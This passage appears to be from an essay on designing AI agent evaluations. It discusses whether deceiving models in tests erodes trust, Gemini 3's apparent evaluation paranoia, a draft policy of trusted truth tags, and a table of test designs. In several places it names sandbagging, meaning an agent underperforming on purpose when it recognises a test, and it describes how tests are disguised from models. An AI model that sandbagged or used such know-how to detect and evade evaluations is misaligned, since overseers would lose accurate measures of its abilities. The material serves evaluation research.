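Realistic content, false clocks and shadow execution can all involve telling an agent things that aren't true. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, argues that models have good reason to doubt what developers tell them, because developers control much of what a model sees and remembers and routinely test models in made-up situations. This doubt would be a problem if a developer wanted to make a sincere offer, such as a reward for not sandbagging, because a model used to invented situations might assume that the reward is invented too.

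One reply is that withholding information differs from lying. Naming a rented server `annas-laptop` gives the agent false information, while using a neutral hostname or removing a file does not. An operator who only removes information from the environment, or applies the same restrictions everywhere, can avoid most of the problem. This reply doesn't cover tests that need an imaginary company or a fake payment.

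For those tests, the essay suggests telling models that some of what they see is false, without saying which parts. Finnveden would no longer call this deception, and expects the uncertainty to preserve most of the benefit. But a model that believes this warning may also doubt real situations. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a model that already did.

Gemini's doubts are not good evidence that deceptive tests cause distrust. Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced Gemini 3 Flash's confusion about dates mostly to the example answers used in fine-tuning. The confusion persisted when the team trained the base model on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they used another set of answers to the same kinds of prompts. They didn't investigate whether deceptive tests had influenced the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers. Testing a model doesn't change it, so false scenarios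 could affect later models only through training or through published accounts that those models read.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes a way to protect trust without giving up such tests. A developer would reserve a pair of special tags for statements it promises are true. It would train its models to recognise the tags and would block outside users from inserting them. It would use the tags rarely, so their absence wouldn't suggest a lie. The policy would allow a false hostname outside the tags but, with narrow exceptions, would forbid false statements inside them. The developer would also keep records of tests that deceive a model, so it could later compensate the model for any harm. Forethought wrote the draft for an imaginary company and describes it as a rough note.

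How a model acts on its doubts also matters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that someone may deceive the model to trigger a harmful intervention, and asks Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to proceed over drastic action. A model that follows this advice can doubt a situation and still act as though something may be at stake.

### Choosing a design for each purpose

A propensity test measures what an agent chooses to do, so it benefits most from matching deployment. For a capability test, which measures what an agent can do, the available tools and information usually matter more than disguising the test.

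Protecting a benchmark's answers doesn't require disguising the test environment. Keeping the operator's identity secret requires neutral names and sometimes conflicts with realism. For example, replaying real work can bring details of customers and staff into the sandbox, where an agent with outside access might pass them on.

| Purpose | Most suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity test | Replay real work to estimate everyday behaviour, and use realistic audits for rare temptations. Use the same machine settings as in deployment. | Simulated tool replies may be inconsistent, and high-stakes tasks may still look like tests. |
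| Capability test | Match the tools and information available in deployment, but remove the answers. Try several harnesses and report the highest confirmed score. | An agent that recognises the test may sandbag. |
| Benchmark integrity | Strip out answers, scoring code and later version history, and block other routes to them. | Copies may exist elsewhere, including in the model's training data. |
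| Operator secrecy | Use neutral names in tests and deployment, and keep credentials and internal services out of reach. | The agent needs only one overlooked name or connection. |
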